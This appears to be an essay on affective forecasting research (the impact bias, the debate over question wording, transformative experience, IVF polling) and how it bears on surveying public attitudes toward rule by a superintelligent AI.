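Gilbert and colleagues studied how academics predict their feelings about a decision that can end a career. They asked assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be in each of the ten years after getting or failing to get tenure (a permanent post). They then compared these predictions with the happiness of former assistant professors who had already received their decision.

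| Time since the decision | Predicted with tenure | Reported with tenure | Predicted without tenure | Reported without tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| 6 to 10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years, but the difference between the two groups who had been through it was about 0.5. The professors' predictions for the later years were fairly accurate, so they knew they would recover eventually but not how soon.

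This famous result comes from a small sample. Only 33 assistant professors made predictions, and only seven people in the comparison had been refused tenure in the previous five years. The standard error of the 0.5-point difference is about 0.8, so the real difference could plausibly be 2 points. The predictions and the reports also came from different people. Those who would have suffered most from a refusal may have worked hardest to avoid one, so the candidates who were refused would be those who cared less.

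To get around this, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, had predicted that their happiness a month after a loss would be 4.07, but they reported 5.33. Before the election they also rated the prospects of the winner, George W. Bush, as governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to think the same afterwards. A month later they gave him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office. This sample was also small, because the researchers reached only 25 of their 57 voters again.

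Across these two studies and one on romantic break-ups, people overestimated how long they would feel bad much more than how long they would feel good. If this held for AI futures, people would exaggerate the misery of losing self-government more than the joy of cured diseases, and polls would make the case for caution look stronger than it is. But Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the bad events may simply have been bigger than the good ones, and people in the California study overestimated something pleasant.

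### "In general, how happy will you feel?"

The usual evidence for the impact bias comes from survey questions whose wording can itself affect the answers. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time later. After the event, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that many people misunderstand the first question. For example, people who have just been told to imagine an election result think the question is about how they will feel when they think of that result.

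Levine and colleagues tested this with the 2008 US presidential election. Three weeks beforehand, 394 students who preferred Barack Obama or John McCain predicted how happy they would feel just after an Obama victory. A random half were asked "In general, how happy will you feel?" and the rest were asked how happy they would feel about Obama being elected. The wording made no difference. Obama's supporters averaged 7.43 out of 9 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one, and McCain's supporters averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

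One to three days after Obama won, the researchers again randomly assigned people a general or a specific question, this time about their current feelings. The next table shows the gap between prediction and report in standard deviations. A positive number means people had predicted a more extreme feeling than they reported.

| Supporters of | Asked how happy they felt in general | Asked how happy they felt about the result |
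|---|---|---|
| Obama | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| McCain | 1.44 | 0.05 |

McCain's supporters correctly predicted that Obama's victory would displease them, and were wrong only if they were predicting how they would feel about life in general. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 when the later question mentioned the election result and 0.30 when it did not.

In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students the general question about the next presidential election, then asked what they had taken it to mean. Depending on how the researchers described the choices, 75% or 81% said they had understood it as about the election. These students predicted more happiness than those who had read the question literally. The descriptions of the election reading shared more words with the question, which may have led some students to choose it, but they had made their predictions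 before seeing the descriptions.

The clearest test used exam grades. Some students answered the general question in the usual way. Others first said how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so they were unlikely to read the general question as asking the same thing again. Most students then got a lower grade than they had expected. The average error was 1.94 points on a nine-point scale with the usual questionnaire and 0.63 with the clearer one, so the two additional questions removed about two thirds of the error.

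Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. The average overestimate, again in standard deviations, depended on what the researchers later asked participants and when they asked it.

| Later question | Immediately after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 estimate differed significantly from zero. But the 0.37 estimate is based on few studies, and its margin of error runs from −0.04 to 0.78, so the bias could still be substantial.

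### "Alive and well", or both dead and alive

Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in 1998. In their view, people who forget that they will later have other things on their mind have made a real mistake about the future, whatever question they were asked. In later experiments, they had also asked students how they would feel only minutes after a bad event, when it would still be fresh, and still found the bias.

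In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, classifying studies badly, mixing conditions designed to have opposite effects and miscoding some results. They argued that, once these errors are corrected, the evidence shows that people do overestimate the initial strength of their feelings. They also proposed other explanations for the experiments. For example, the two additional questions about grades might have widened students' attention instead of clarifying what the researchers meant.

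*Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, the rejoinder by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), makes concessions about the size of the bias but not about the effect of the question. Under Wilson and Gilbert's corrections, people overestimate their feelings about an event by about half a standard deviation, both immediately and after a delay. Levine and colleagues reject most of those corrections, but show that even with them, the error after a delay is larger for general feelings than for feelings about the event. They also report that students who got the additional questions expected to think about their grade as much as the other students did, which counts against the idea that the questions had widened their attention.

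Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment on timing for their rejoinder. One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article, averaging 4.92 out of 9. Others read the article and reported how they felt. The average was 4.33 for those who reported at once, 3.41 for those who first answered two questions about the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. Levine and colleagues count the predictions as accurate for immediate feelings because the gap between the two was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gap was still twice its standard error, so a small overestimate is quite likely. The larger drop within two minutes supports their claim that Gilbert's "few minutes later" was already too late to measure a first reaction.

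Both sides accept that people overestimate how much one event will change their lives overall. They disagree about how much of the measured error comes from misunderstanding the question, and the exam study suggests that it can be more than half. A pollster who asks "How happy would you be in a society governed by AI?" runs the same risk, because some people will answer about an ordinary day and others about the moments when they think about AI being in charge. The exam study offers a remedy that would also work here. The pollster could first ask how people would feel whenever they thought about the AI's rule, then whether this would affect their overall mood, and finally how satisfied they would be with their lives.

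The answer to the first question may describe only rare moments, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it. Levine and colleagues point out that years after a child's death, parents may feel much as they did before it on most days, but this doesn't justify letting their other children play in traffic.

### Becoming a vampire

Better questions or more reflection might reduce forecasting errors. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more fundamental difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A person who weighs outcomes by their probabilities also has to put a value on each outcome.

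Paul argues that people can't assign values to the outcomes of some choices, because those values depend on what an experience is like, and only having the experience reveals that. Her best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that a human can't understand what it's like. The change would also alter what you care about, so it is unclear whether you should go by your present preferences or by those you would have as a vampire. Paul thinks that real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. In her view, people can rationally make such a choice to discover what the new life is like, but not because they expect to enjoy it.

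Several philosophers replied that we can learn the value of an experience from other people. A person who has never had children can ask parents how it went, or look up how satisfied parents are with their lives. In 2015, Elizabeth Harman defended relying on such testimony, and Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argued that people often have enough evidence to form reasonable expectations. Paul had considered this reply. She argues that people can't tell from an average how they themselves will respond, and that someone who decides on statistics alone has set aside their own point of view on a matter central to their life.

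The psychological evidence favours Paul's critics, at least on prediction. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known such a person thought that bad moods outweighed good ones, by 43% to 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought that good moods outweighed bad ones, by 53% to 20%, which is closer to what people with paraplegia report. The comparison was not randomised, but knowing someone with paraplegia seems to correct much of the error.

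None of this helps with superintelligence, because nobody has spent years living alongside one, and the nearest substitutes are weak. People who use AI agents at work can describe that experience, but not life in a society where machines outperform everyone at everything. People who have lived under rulers they couldn't vote out can describe only human rulers. The finding that people adapt sooner than they expect comes from studies of individuals who lost a partner, a job or an election while the rest of their world stayed much the same. It may not carry over to a change that affects everyone at once.

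Even testimony from people living in such a world would be hard to interpret. In the vampire thought experiment, people who have become vampires recommend it, but their preferences changed when they became vampires. Similarly, a superintelligence able to govern a country might also be able to make its citizens content, and their reports would then be little evidence of whether people today should want the same.

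### The first "test-tube baby"

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, is an example of how opinion can change when something unprecedented becomes real. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans reportedly considered it "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. When Gallup polled Americans the following month, 60% favoured the procedure and a little over a quarter opposed it. Just over half said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 70% called access to IVF a good thing and 8% a bad thing.

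The Harris and Gallup polls don't show that people feared IVF until they saw a healthy baby, so they can't support a prediction that opposition to superintelligence would fade in the same way. Harris asked about God's will, whereas Gallup's question reportedly set the objection that the procedure was "not natural" against the benefit of a child for a couple who couldn't have one. A person could believe that IVF offends God and still think a childless couple should be free to use it. Nine years of social change also separate the two polls, and the 1978 poll came within weeks of the birth, too early for testimony about how such children and their parents fared.

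It is also unclear whether the opponents of 1969 had made a forecasting error. Someone who objected to IVF on religious grounds need not have expected parents to be unhappy, so happy parents don't refute the objection. IVF is also a comparison chosen with hindsight. Human cloning has seemed close since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, yet in Gallup's polls since 2001 only around one American in ten has called it morally acceptable.

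A more important difference is that couples choose IVF one at a time, so a doubtful public could learn from the volunteers' results while carrying on as before. With superintelligence, people who declined to volunteer might have to live with the outcome anyway, and they might not be able to reverse it.

### Contentment and self-government

The religious objection to IVF doesn't depend on how anyone expects to feel, and people can have similar preferences about AI. Two people might both tell a pollster that they oppose rule by a benevolent superintelligence. One thinks they would be miserable under it, while the other admits that they would probably be content but believes that human beings should govern themselves.

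Forecasting errors undermine only the first person's answer. If people recover sooner than they expect and spend most days thinking about something else, then "I would be miserable" is probably an exaggeration. The second person has made no prediction about their feelings, so the research does not challenge their answer. Paul's argument does not challenge it either, because it concerns choices based on what an experience would be like. Someone who refuses to become a vampire because vampires drink blood can make that choice without knowing what drinking it is like.

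A pair of questions could separate the two kinds of preference. The AI in both is the same.

| Question | Wording |
|---|---|
| First | A superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare could take over the government of your country for good. Should it? |
| Second | Now suppose you knew that people, including you, would be exactly as satisfied with their lives under the AI as under human government, both on ordinary days and when they thought about who governs. Should it take over? |

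The second question states how the inhabitants feel, as some of Tegmark's scenarios do, because the comparison with the first question depends on it. Suppose 100 people answered as follows, again with invented numbers.

| First answer | Second answer | People | Likely basis of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 45 | Something other than expected feelings |
| No | Yes | 25 | Expecting to be less content under the AI |
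| Yes | Yes | 25 | Something other than expected feelings |
| Yes | No | 5 | Expecting to be more content under the AI |

Asking only the first question would show 70% opposed. Research on affective forecasting gives a reason to doubt the answers of the 25 people who switched from no to yes and the five who switched from yes to no, but not those of the 70 who gave the same answer both times.

"Something other than expected feelings" includes more than a belief in self-government. Some of the 45 may fear that the AI would not be benevolent. Others may not have accepted the assumption about satisfaction, as happens with the experience machine. The pollster would need to ask them why they answered as they did. People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so a random half of the sample should get only the second question.

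People's values can also change after the event. Richards's supporters thought more highly of Bush after he won, and citizens of an AI state might come to think that self-government had never mattered much. A survey of their satisfaction could not settle whether they had been wrong to value it before or had only got used to losing it, because that is a moral question.
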